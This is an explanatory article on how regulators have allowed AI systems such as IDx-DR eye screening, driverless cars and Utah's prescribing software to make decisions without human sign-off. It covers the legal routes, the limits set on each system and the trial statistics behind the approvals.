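# Regulatory approvals that let AI systems decide without human sign-off

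## What these approvals allow, and what they leave to people

For most artificial intelligence in medicine and transport, a person checks the system's output before anything happens. In a few cases, regulators have allowed a system's individual decisions to take effect without that check. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done so for software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease, California for cars that drive with nobody behind the wheel, and Utah, in stages since 2026, for software that prescribes medicines. Sign-off means a qualified person's approval of an individual decision before it takes effect. A system is autonomous if its decisions take effect without sign-off, within stated limits, and assistive if a qualified person reviews its output before anybody acts on it.

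The eye-screening approval is the oldest of the three. It applies, for example, to a woman with diabetes who visits her family doctor's practice. She sees well and has never been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy, which is damage from diabetes to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. A staff member with a few hours' training in retinal photography takes two pictures of each eye, one centred on the optic disc and one on the macula. The pictures go to a server, where software called IDx-DR checks whether they are good enough to use. If not, the operator tries again, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. The software then returns one of two results without an eye specialist looking at the pictures. Lee (2018), writing for the American Academy of Ophthalmology, described the two results as more than mild retinopathy, with referral to an eye care professional, and a negative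 result, with rescreening in 12 months.

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, sets narrow limits on that result. A medical device's intended use is the legally binding statement of what it decides, for whom, and with what equipment. IDx-DR is intended to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have no earlier retinopathy diagnosis, using pictures from one camera model, the Topcon NW400. Only a physician can order the test. Physicians should review the result and advise the patient about any referral, and an eye care provider examines referred patients and decides on treatment. When the software cannot produce a result, someone has to retest the patient at once or refer her, because the cause may be a cataract or serious retinopathy.

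People also have to check for all other eye problems. The label carries a warning that IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma, although people with diabetes may have a higher risk of it. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that 11 of the 819 people in the trial behind the approval had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and that the software flagged only five of them. The software was built to detect retinopathy, so missing the other six was not an error in the ordinary sense, but a specialist reading the same photographs might have noticed the enlarged cups.

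A positive result also gets much more human attention than a negative one. A specialist examines patients who test positive and will discover a false alarm, while those who test negative go home for a year. The FDA accepted this partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, so the next screening offers another chance to find it, and partly because every patient should still see an eye care professional as usual. The second reason is weaker because, as Abràmoff and colleagues point out, fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, which is why a test in the doctor's office was wanted.

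### Four things that go by the name of autonomy

The word "autonomous" covers four different arrangements: deciding without human sign-off, acting on the decision, deciding with only later review, and overruling a person.

The eye approval lets the software decide without sign-off. Abràmoff and colleagues define autonomy as a use that removes the requirement for review by human experts. According to Muoio, in *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy*, the FDA described IDx-DR as the first device it had authorized to give a screening decision without a clinician's interpretation. The label still asks physicians to review the results, but this means reviewing the software's decision. Few family doctors are comfortable judging a retina, so their review can catch a lost referral but is unlikely to catch a misread photograph. *Artificial intelligence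 in retinal care* describes the "autonomous" label as meaning that no physician reviews the images at the point of care, and that the software picks out people for referral and leaves the final diagnosis to others.

Acting on the decision is a further step, and the clearest account of it comes from medical billing. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the American Medical Association's terms for software that does part of a doctor's work, and divides autonomous services into three levels. (Co-author Michael Abràmoff founded IDx and led its trial.) At level I, the device offers a diagnosis or a plan, and a clinician must act to carry it out. At level II, the device starts the action, with an alert and a chance to override it. At level III, the device acts, and a clinician who disagrees has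 to step in unprompted. On a plain reading, IDx-DR belongs at level I, since a person still has to make the referral. If the scale is applied to roads, a driverless car belongs at level III, because it brakes before anyone could object. Prescribing software falls somewhere between them, because it can issue a renewal but a pharmacist still dispenses the medicine.

A system may also decide alone while people check all or a sample of its decisions after they take effect. Utah's prescribing pilots start with prior review, in which a person checks each decision before it takes effect, and move to later review as evidence builds up. The eye approval requires less checking than that. The FDA's special controls for this type of device cover software testing, clinical data, operator training and labelling, but they do not require anyone to re-read a sample of the images that the software has cleared.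 Prior review of driving decisions is impossible in practice, so the companies and the state are left to study crashes and other incidents afterwards.

None of the three approvals lets a system overrule a person. A doctor who distrusts a negative result can refer the patient anyway. In aviation, by contrast, pilots follow the collision-avoidance system even when an air traffic controller has told them to do something else.

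Most of these systems do not decide every case. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal analysis of European data protection law, places systems that make the medical decision but ask for human input in certain instances in a separate category called partial automation. Handing a case to a person instead of deciding it is called escalation. It affects how accuracy claims should be read, because a system that passes its hard cases to people will look more accurate on the cases it keeps.

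| Date | Regulator | Decision handed over | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | FDA | IDx-DR: whether retinal photographs show more than mild diabetic retinopathy | Take the photographs, explain the result, arrange the referral, examine and treat |
| August 2020, November 2022, July 2026 | FDA | EyeArt, AEYE-DS and iPredict-DR: detection of diabetic retinopathy | Much the same tasks |
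| From 2018 | California | Driverless cars: steering, speed and braking within the operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car may drive itself) | Define the domain, monitor the fleet, help a car that asks |
| From 2026, in stages | Utah | Prescribing software: renewal of certain prescriptions | Review decisions, at first beforehand and later afterwards; take escalated cases; dispense |

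### How rare such approvals are

The FDA has authorized many devices that use AI, and the number is growing quickly. MedTech Dive's August 2026 figure of more than 1,000 is a safe minimum. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorizations on the agency's public list as of mid-October 2026, with decisions dated from 1995 to 29 June 2026. These cover about 1,195 distinct devices, because a new version of an old product can appear as a separate entry. In 2025 alone, the FDA granted 335 authorizations. The agency cautions that the list is incomplete.

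Very little of this list concerns AI that decides alone. About three quarters of the entries are in radiology. About 399 have product codes for imaging equipment such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, where the AI typically sharpens the picture or helps to position the patient. Only ten entries are in ophthalmology. The list has no field for autonomy. It records only a date, a submission number, a device name, a company, a review panel and a product code, which don't show whether a clinician checks the output.

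Devices that share IDx-DR's product code can at least be counted. Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists eight authorizations under that code between April 2018 and July 2026, from four makers, several of them for updated versions of the same product. The newest, for iPredict-DR, is dated 2 July 2026 in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, a few days after Alshahrani's count ends. The other seven are roughly 0.4% of the 1,614 in that count.

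Other autonomous devices may well be listed under other codes, and a looser definition of "autonomous" gives a very different share. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) sorted 104 devices that the FDA authorized between May 2021 and April 2023. It classed 52% as assistive, meaning users had to confirm or approve what the device provided, 27% as giving autonomous information and 21% as making autonomous decisions. That last group would be about 22 devices, but only three authorizations under the retinopathy code fall within those two years, so most of the 22 must do something else.

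Whether stroke software counts as autonomous depends on the definition. In 2018 the FDA authorized a program that notifies a stroke team when a brain scan suggests a blocked artery, and Alshahrani found 85 later clearances under the same code. These programs send alerts without waiting for a person's approval, so they can count as autonomous in what they do, but clinicians still look at the scan and make the diagnosis. The share of autonomous devices could be a fifth or more if the definition covers any software that does something before a person confirms it, but is probably very small if the software must report a clinical conclusion that no clinician has drawn from the data. Retinal screening devices are the clearest family that meets the stricter definition.

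### The numbers behind an approval

An approval to decide without sign-off depends on a claim about how often the system is wrong, and all such claims use a few statistical terms. Suppose 20 of 100 people have a disease according to the reference standard, the independent judgment or outcome treated as the correct answer. For IDx-DR, this came from expert readers at a specialist centre, who worked from wider and better photographs than the software had. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software detects. If it flags 18 of the 20, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. If it clears 72 of the other 80, its specificity is also 90%.

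Another 20 sick people might have given 16 or 19 correct results instead of 18. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Statisticians calculate it by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. If a test detects 18 of 20 sick people, its sensitivity is 90% and the interval runs from roughly 70% to 97%. If it detects 180 of 200, the sensitivity is still 90%, but the interval shrinks to about 85% to 93%. IDx-DR detected 173 of 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4% with an interval of 81.9% to 92.9%. It missed the other 25, who received the result that means "come back in a year".

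A patient who receives a result wants to know how likely it is to be right. In the small example, the software flags 26 people, 18 of them correctly, so a positive result is right 69% of the time. If the same software tests 1,000 people of whom only 20 have the disease, it still finds 18 of them but also flags 98 healthy people, so a positive result is right only about 16% of the time. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases. A sound trial in a population where the disease is common can therefore give a poor idea of how many needless referrals a clinic will see.

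Some evidence consists only of an agreement rate, the share of a system's decisions that reviewing clinicians endorse, with no reference standard to check those decisions against. An agreement rate is easier to collect than a comparison with a reference standard, but harder to interpret. A clinician who sees the system's answer first may be swayed by it, and a mistake made by both the system and the clinician is counted as a success.

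Regulators also meet the case in which a trial finds no errors at all. It is tempting to conclude that the error rate is zero, or close to it. Suppose the true rate is p and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no error in n cases is then (1 − p)^n. The largest p that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

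For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. By this "rule of three", if n cases contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. If reviewers check 300 prescription renewals and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 1,000 errors a year in a system that issues 100,000 renewals annually.

The same rule also gives the number of decisions needed to show that a harm is rare. Showing with the same confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than one decision in a million takes about three million decisions in which it never occurs. A clinic can gather a few hundred cases for a screening test, but nobody can run a comparable trial for fatal crashes before the first car goes on the road.

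Even a correct calculation depends on assumptions that can easily fail in a pilot. The cases have to resemble those the system will handle later, and the reviewers have to notice the errors. If they catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Pooling results across medicines can also mislead. Three hundred clean renewals spread evenly over 30 medicines give only ten per medicine, and ten clean renewals are compatible with an error rate of about 26% for that medicine.

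## Choosing the decision and the legal route

A statute may require a person to make a decision, no matter how accurate the software is. If the law doesn't require this, a developer that wants its software to decide without human sign-off needs a regulator with the power to approve the software and a definition of the decision narrow enough to test.

### Laws that require a person

The broadest rule is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in *Chapter III Rights of the data subject*. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An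 organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, but this review happens after the decision and only if the person asks for it.

Fewer exceptions are available for medical software. The GDPR treats health data as a special category, and an automated decision may use them only if the patient has explicitly consented or if the processing is necessary for substantial public interest under a specific law. Both routes require suitable safeguards. A European clinic therefore could not rely on its contract with the patient to run an autonomous eye test.

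In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. A family doctor who passes on a retinal result without being able to judge the photographs is in a rather similar position to that lender, although the court was not considering medicine. The United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 with its own version, which puts the test for a solely automated decision in the statute. Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions* explains that a decision meets this test if it has no "meaningful human involvement".

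Article 22 may change soon. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. An April 2026 note to national negotiators, Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions. The compromise would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would help lenders and insurers but do little for medical software, which cannot rely on the contract exception alone. The member states have since agreed on a negotiating position on the wider package, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, and talks will begin once the European Parliament has settled its own.

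The EU's AI Act requires oversight of the system instead of giving the affected person a right. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Nobody has to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An autonomous system can therefore comply if a competent person is watching it and can intervene.

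These duties were set to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, which in the original Act included medical devices. The Council adopted the regulation on 29 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) noted that the Council and Parliament had both favoured those dates for the duties before they began to negotiate.

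Professional licensing laws are older than either regulation and can be stricter. In the United States, the FDA decides whether a company may sell a medical device, but the states decide who may practise medicine, so FDA authorization does not give software a licence to practise. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), only a licensed natural person may practise medicine in California, and AI may not diagnose or treat a patient. A prescription requires an appropriate prior examination and a medical indication. Physicians may use AI as a tool, and they don't have to see the patient in person or in real time if remote care meets the standard a careful physician would follow. Utah had to waive some of its own rules before software there could renew prescriptions.

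California added to these limits on 30 September 2026 with AB 1979. According to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices may not use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for licensed professionals. They must also take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals who use decision-support software can still exercise independent judgment. An earlier version would have required reasonable steps to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on such software, and it expected a professional to review and approve the decision. Legislators removed that part, so the law does not require sign-off every time AI informs a decision.

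AB 1979's effect on autonomous screening is less clear. A lawyer could argue that reading a retinal photograph is diagnosis, which only a licensed person may do, or that the software runs a test a physician has ordered, as a laboratory machine does. Neither the Medical Board's analysis nor the legislature's digest mentions an exemption for FDA-authorized devices. A California clinic that uses IDx-DR would want to check the statute's full text or ask its licensing board.

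In arguing for the bill, its author, Assemblymember Bonta, cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they used a systematically biased model. She concluded that technology should assist clinicians, not replace them, but acknowledged that keeping a human in the loop is not a complete safeguard. If clinicians accept a bad model's errors, a law that requires their approval may protect patients less than its supporters expect.

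Governor Gavin Newsom approved a comparable rule for employment on the same day. From 1 July 2027, SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire workers. They may still rely on one "primarily" if a person corroborates the decision, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, work product or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* described the rule too broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

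This is prior review with some substance, because the reviewer has to look at evidence and cannot simply endorse a score. But the statute does not define "primarily", so an employer that treats a score as one factor among several could claim that the duty to corroborate never arose. The penalties are also modest. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists a civil penalty of $500 per violation, with enforcement by the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Legislators removed an earlier provision that would have let workers sue for damages, and a union can waive the law's protections in a collective agreement.

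SB 947 is also much narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025. That bill covered hiring, promotion and job assignments as well as firing, and also protected independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. SB 947 therefore doesn't cover a California employer's use of an algorithm to reject an applicant, although other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply.

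### Which approval route is open

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from FDA authorization if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with the kind of medical information clinicians ordinarily use, and it must offer recommendations to a health professional rather than a patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

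The exemption relies on the professional to catch the software's mistakes. A doctor can check a drug recommendation if the program shows the guideline, the patient's kidney function and the rule that connects them. If the program returns only a risk score from a model she cannot examine, she can accept or reject the score but cannot check it, so the FDA has to examine the software instead. The agency's January 2026 guidance on decision-support software kept the condition of independent review but relaxed some earlier positions. For example, the agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against software solely because it offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate.

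No autonomous system can meet that condition, since nobody reviews its decision before it takes effect. IDx-DR would fail anyway because it analyses images. Developers of autonomous systems need one of the routes below.

| Route | Who decides | When they judge the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| De Novo classification (US) | FDA | Before sale |
| 510(k) clearance (US) | FDA | Before sale, by comparison with an existing device |
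| Premarket approval (US) | FDA | Before sale, with the heaviest demands |
| CE marking (EU) | A notified body, for all but the lowest-risk devices | Before sale, then at regular audits and renewals |
| Vehicle permit (California) | State agencies | Before each permit, then from incident reports |
| Vehicle type approval (Europe) | A national approval authority | Before sale, then through checks on vehicles in use |
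| Sandbox waiver (Utah) | The state's AI policy office, with other state agencies | Partly before the trial, mostly during it |

US law puts a medical device with no equivalent on the market in class III, the highest risk class, by default, whatever its actual risk. If the risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask for a lower class through De Novo classification. The FDA agrees if it can write rules, called special controls, that give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. These rules bind every later device of the same type, so the first applicant's evidence helps set the standard for its competitors.

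The FDA used this route for IDx-DR in 2018 and set fairly demanding controls. A maker must test sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under the conditions in which clinics will use the device. It must also measure how much results vary between operators and between cameras. If it counts both eyes of one patient, it may not treat them as independent cases in its statistics. It must supply a training programme, show through user testing that it works, and write a protocol that identifies which later changes to the device could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

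Later products could apply for 510(k) clearance, in which the FDA decides whether a new device is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed one. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Many 510(k) applications contain no clinical trial, but the makers of EyeArt and AEYE-DS had to provide clinical data because the special controls for retinal software require it.

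In Europe the manufacturer usually applies to a notified body, a private or public organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default, class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or unnecessary surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The rule doesn't mention autonomy, so a program that advises a radiologist and a program that replaces one can fall into the same class, although the notified body should ask for different evidence because the intended uses differ.

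The legal route for automated cars differs between the United States and Europe. American manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal safety standards, and the federal regulator can investigate and order a recall afterwards. Permission to drive without a person comes largely from the states, and California grants it in stages. In Europe, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in December 2021, under a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. Drive Pilot could drive in slow motorway traffic while the person behind the wheel did something else, but that person had to be ready to take over.

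In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator suspends stated rules for a limited trial on agreed conditions. Much of the evidence comes from the trial itself. This suits decisions for which nobody has good data yet, but the first patients or customers bear part of the risk of testing the system. How much risk they bear depends on how the conditions limit the early decisions. A waiver covers only the rules of the government that grants it, so Utah can suspend its own licensing rules but cannot exempt a company from federal device law.

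### How applicants draw the limits

An approval covers a medical device only for its intended use and subject to the warnings on its label, and an automated vehicle only within its operational design domain. The table compares IDx-DR with Cruise's paid driverless taxi service in San Francisco, one of the first of its kind, which California's Public Utilities Commission approved in June 2022.

| Limit | IDx-DR, 2018 | Cruise, 2022 |
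|---|---|---|
| People or places | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Selected streets in San Francisco |
| Equipment | One camera model, the Topcon NW400 | A fleet of up to 30 cars |
| Conditions of use | Photographs good enough to analyse | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour |
| What the system decides | More than mild retinopathy, or a negative result | Steering, speed and braking |
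| Exclusions | Pregnancy; persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters; past laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye; certain known retinal diseases | Heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet and snow |

Most of IDx-DR's exclusions have a clear medical reason. Retinopathy can progress quickly in pregnancy, so telling a pregnant woman to return in 12 months would be unsafe even if the software had read her photographs correctly. A patient with floaters or blurred vision already has a reason to see a specialist. Laser treatment leaves scars that could cause errors in software built for untreated eyes. Cruise's limits kept its cars to low speeds and quiet hours, so a mistake was likely to do less damage.

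California's 2018 rules for driverless cars required the manufacturer to certify that its vehicles could not operate autonomously outside their declared domain, so the car itself had to detect fog or the edge of the map. IDx-DR can reject a blurred photograph, but a retinal photograph cannot show that a patient is pregnant or had floaters last week, so the clinic has to ask. If an assistant forgets, the software still returns a result, and the patient has no way of knowing that it falls outside the approval. A careful reviewer of such an application would want to know which limits the system enforces and which depend on somebody reading the label.

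Applicants can also limit autonomy to one of the possible answers. The Lithuanian company Oxipit did this with ChestLink, which received a class IIb CE certificate in 2022. ChestLink reports a chest X-ray on its own only if it rates the X-ray as normal with high confidence, and it leaves all others to a radiologist. A false alarm therefore does almost no harm, because a radiologist would have read that X-ray anyway. The danger is that the software clears an X-ray that shows an abnormality.

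*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists, whose readings served as the reference standard, found 1,100 of the films abnormal and 429 normal. The software flagged 1,090 of the abnormal films (99.1% sensitivity), including 616 of the 617 that showed a critical abnormality. It cleared only 120 of the normal films (28% specificity), so it could have correctly taken over about 8% of the total workload.

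The sensitivity looks less reassuring to a patient whose film the software has cleared. The software would have reported 130 films as normal, but 10 of them, about one in 13, showed some abnormality. Only one of the ten was critical. By the same standard, the hospitals' original radiology reports had a sensitivity of just 72%, which suggests that the software cleared films more cautiously. That comparison probably makes the software look better than it is, because a radiologist writing for a colleague may leave out a minor finding on purpose. The patients also came from hospitals where most films were abnormal. In a healthier population, a larger share of the cleared films would be truly normal, and the software could take over more of the work.

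Skin Analytics, a British company, uses a similar design for suspected skin cancer. A staff member photographs a mole or other lesion through a magnifying lens, and the company's software, DERM, classifies it. In the autonomous version, patients whose lesions DERM classifies as benign can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist looking at the pictures, while suspicious lesions go to a specialist. DERM received a class III CE certificate for autonomous use in 2025, a higher class than ChestLink's. A missed melanoma can kill, and a patient who has just been told a lesion is benign may not come back for some time.

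The National Health Service has allowed DERM conditionally. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the service in England on which treatments and technologies to use, recommended it for adults on the urgent skin cancer pathway for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. One gap in the evidence was that the studies included few cases from people with black or brown skin. Melanoma is rarer in these groups, so an ordinary study finds very few cancers among them, and DERM could miss many of those cancers while its overall sensitivity stayed high.

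In automated insulin dosing, the system takes only small actions without human sign-off. In September 2016 the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G for people aged 14 and over with type 1 diabetes, through premarket approval, its route for class III devices. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and every five minutes the pump adjusts the background supply of insulin, aiming for a glucose level of 120 milligrams per decilitre. No clinician or patient approves these adjustments. The patient must still enter the carbohydrates in each meal and confirm the larger dose that covers them.

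The pump can raise the background supply only to a ceiling it calculates for each user. If the supply stays at that ceiling for about four hours, or at its minimum for about two and a half, the pump alerts the user and leaves automatic mode. It escalates based on time spent at either limit, without assessing whether a case is difficult, because a long stay there may mean something is wrong, such as a faulty sensor or a blocked tube.

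The main trial had no control group. *Safety of a Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* (Bergenstal et al., 2016) followed 124 people for about three months and compared their results with their own from a two-week period before automatic mode began. Average HbA1c, a measure of blood glucose over the preceding months, fell from 7.4% to 6.9%. Nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin, in 12,389 patient-days, or about 34 years of use. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with one severe episode of low blood sugar per 11 years of use. The bounds on each dose gave the FDA a reason to accept this uncertainty, because they limited how much insulin a faulty decision could deliver before the next glucose reading.

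## Proving accuracy in a clinical trial: diabetic retinopathy

An insulin pump limits the harm of a faulty decision by limiting each dose. Retinal screening software has no equivalent, because a patient whom it wrongly clears goes home for a year however severe her disease is. The case for IDx-DR therefore depended on how often it gave wrong answers, and its maker, IDx, ran a clinical trial to measure this. (The company has since renamed itself Digital Diagnostics, and the software LumineticsCore.)

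### How the trial worked

Ten primary care practices in the United States enrolled 900 people between January and July 2017. All were at least 22 and had diabetes, no eye symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The practices' own staff took the photographs. Abràmoff and colleagues required these operators to confirm that they had never photographed an eye, and gave them only four hours of training for the whole trial. Experienced photographers would probably have produced better results, but the FDA would have learned little from those results about how the system performs in a family doctor's office.

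If the software rejected the photographs three times, the operator widened the patient's pupils with drops and could try three more times. A patient whose photographs were still too poor received no result.

The reference standard came from the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has long graded retinal photographs for clinical trials. A photographer certified by the centre photographed each participant again with a different camera. These photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina and were taken in stereoscopic pairs, which show depth. The photographer also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which shows swelling in the retina's layers. Three readers graded the photographs by majority vote on the ETDRS scale, the usual research scale for retinopathy. A participant counted as having more than mild disease if the worse eye was at level 35 or higher,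 or if the macula, the centre of the retina, was swollen. Neither the readers nor the photographers knew the software's result.

IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a shareholder, director and employee of the company. To keep IDx from influencing the results, an outside firm locked the software before the first patient enrolled and carried out any maintenance itself. It also held the images and results in escrow until the data were final. The FDA had commented on the endpoints and the statistical plan in advance.

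Of the 900 people, 892 completed the procedures. Forty of them had no complete grading from the reading centre, which left 852 with a reference diagnosis. The software gave a result for 819 of these, or 96.1%, and rejected the photographs of the other 33.

The 73 people who dropped out at these two stages differed from the 819 in the analysis. Among the 73, 48% had clouded lenses or lenses that the graders could not assess, compared with 10% of the 819. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the 819. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but in a simple comparison of Black participants with everyone else, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand trials. The published figures don't show how many of the 73 the software rejected and how many had no reference grading, so we can't tell whether the software rejects Black patients'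 photographs more often.

The trial also needed enough people with the disease to measure sensitivity. Partway through, investigators began to seek out people with poorly controlled diabetes, who are more likely to have retinopathy. These recruits accounted for 101 of the 198 cases used to estimate sensitivity.

### Two sets of results and an 85% goal

The counts for the 819 people are as follows.

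| Software's result | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

These counts give an observed sensitivity of 87.4% and specificity of 89.5%, the figures used in the conclusions of the FDA's decision summary. The trial paper's abstract instead gives 87.2% and 90.7%, which come from a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, that the investigators had specified in advance.

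The model barely changed the sensitivity. It used the Firth adjustment, a standard correction for small samples, which in a case this simple amounts to adding half a person to each outcome and gives 173.5/199 = 87.2%. For specificity, the model estimated how the software would have performed if the trial had not recruited extra people with high blood sugar. Of the 621 people without the disease, 403 were ordinary recruits and 218 were extra recruits. A specificity of 90.7% among the ordinary recruits implies about 87% among the extra recruits. The paper's figure of 90.7% is therefore the better guide to an average clinic, but a clinic whose patients have poorly controlled diabetes should expect more false alarms.

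The decision summary gives a confidence interval of 81.9% to 92.9% for the observed sensitivity, but Innolitics' record of a later clearance, for revised software, gives an upper limit of 91.7% for the same count. The 91.7% figure matches a standard exact calculation.

According to the paper, the sensitivity exceeded a goal of 85%. The estimate was 87.2%, but its interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so a true sensitivity of 83% would also fit the data. The trial could still succeed because formal success required enough evidence to reject two null hypotheses, that the sensitivity was below 75% and that the specificity was below 77.5%. The 85% goal and a matching 82.5% goal for specificity were the alternative hypotheses, which reflected the expected enrolment and the regulatory requirements.

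The software found 173 of the 198 cases. That was more than the roughly 161 (81%) needed to rule out a sensitivity of 75%, but fewer than the roughly 179 (90%) needed to show with the same confidence that the true sensitivity was above 85%. The specificity result was stronger, because even the lower limit of its confidence interval, 88.3%, was above the 82.5% goal.

Abràmoff and colleagues also tested how much the 40 people without a reference grading could affect the result, by assuming that the software had been wrong about all of them. Sensitivity then fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, only just above the 75% that the trial had to rule out.

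That test left out the 33 people whose photographs the software had rejected, ten of whom had more than mild retinopathy. If clinics refer everyone without a result, as the label allows, all ten reach a specialist. The whole procedure then catches 183 of 208 cases, or 88%, but also refers 23 people with mild or no retinopathy. If clinics lose track of the patients without a result, it catches only 173 cases, or 83%.

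### What error rate the FDA accepted

Suppose that clinics test 1,000 people, of whom 100 have more than mild retinopathy. With the paper's figures, the results would be roughly these.

| Software's result | Have the disease | Don't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to a specialist | 87 | 84 |
| Return in 12 months | 13 | 816 |

A positive result is correct in 87 of 171 cases, or 51%. In the trial, positive results were correct 73% of the time because the disease was more than twice as common there. A negative result is correct in 816 of 829 cases, or 98.4%. If the observed specificity of 89.5% is the better estimate, there would be about 94 false positives instead of 84.

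The FDA treated the false alarms as a minor cost, since guidelines already recommend a yearly eye examination for people with diabetes. Missed cases are more serious, but the agency judged that the benefits of earlier detection outweighed this risk. Most of the missed disease was at an early stage. At least 24 of the 25 people the software missed must have been at level 35 on the ETDRS scale, the lowest level that counted as disease in the trial. The software found everyone at level 43 or higher, including all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new blood vessels grow and can bleed. Still, finding all 16 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 17%.

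The FDA also counted on later screenings to catch cases the first one missed. In a smaller study, three operators photographed 24 people ten times each with two cameras, and the software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them. A patient whose disease it misses would therefore probably get the same wrong answer if screened again the next day, and two screenings in a row would probably miss more than the 1.6% of cases expected if misses were random. A later screening helps mainly because the disease may have progressed by then to a stage that the software detects reliably, and it helps only patients who come back.

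Ophthalmologists also miss many cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which board-certified ophthalmologists, examining the retina directly, found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases as defined by the same grading standard. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lim, Regillo and colleagues, 2022) compared ophthalmologists with the EyeArt software on the same eyes. The ophthalmologists examined 999 eyes through dilated pupils and identified 27.7% of those with more than mild retinopathy, while EyeArt identified 96.4%. General ophthalmologists identified 35 of 170 such eyes, and retina specialists identified 22 of 37.

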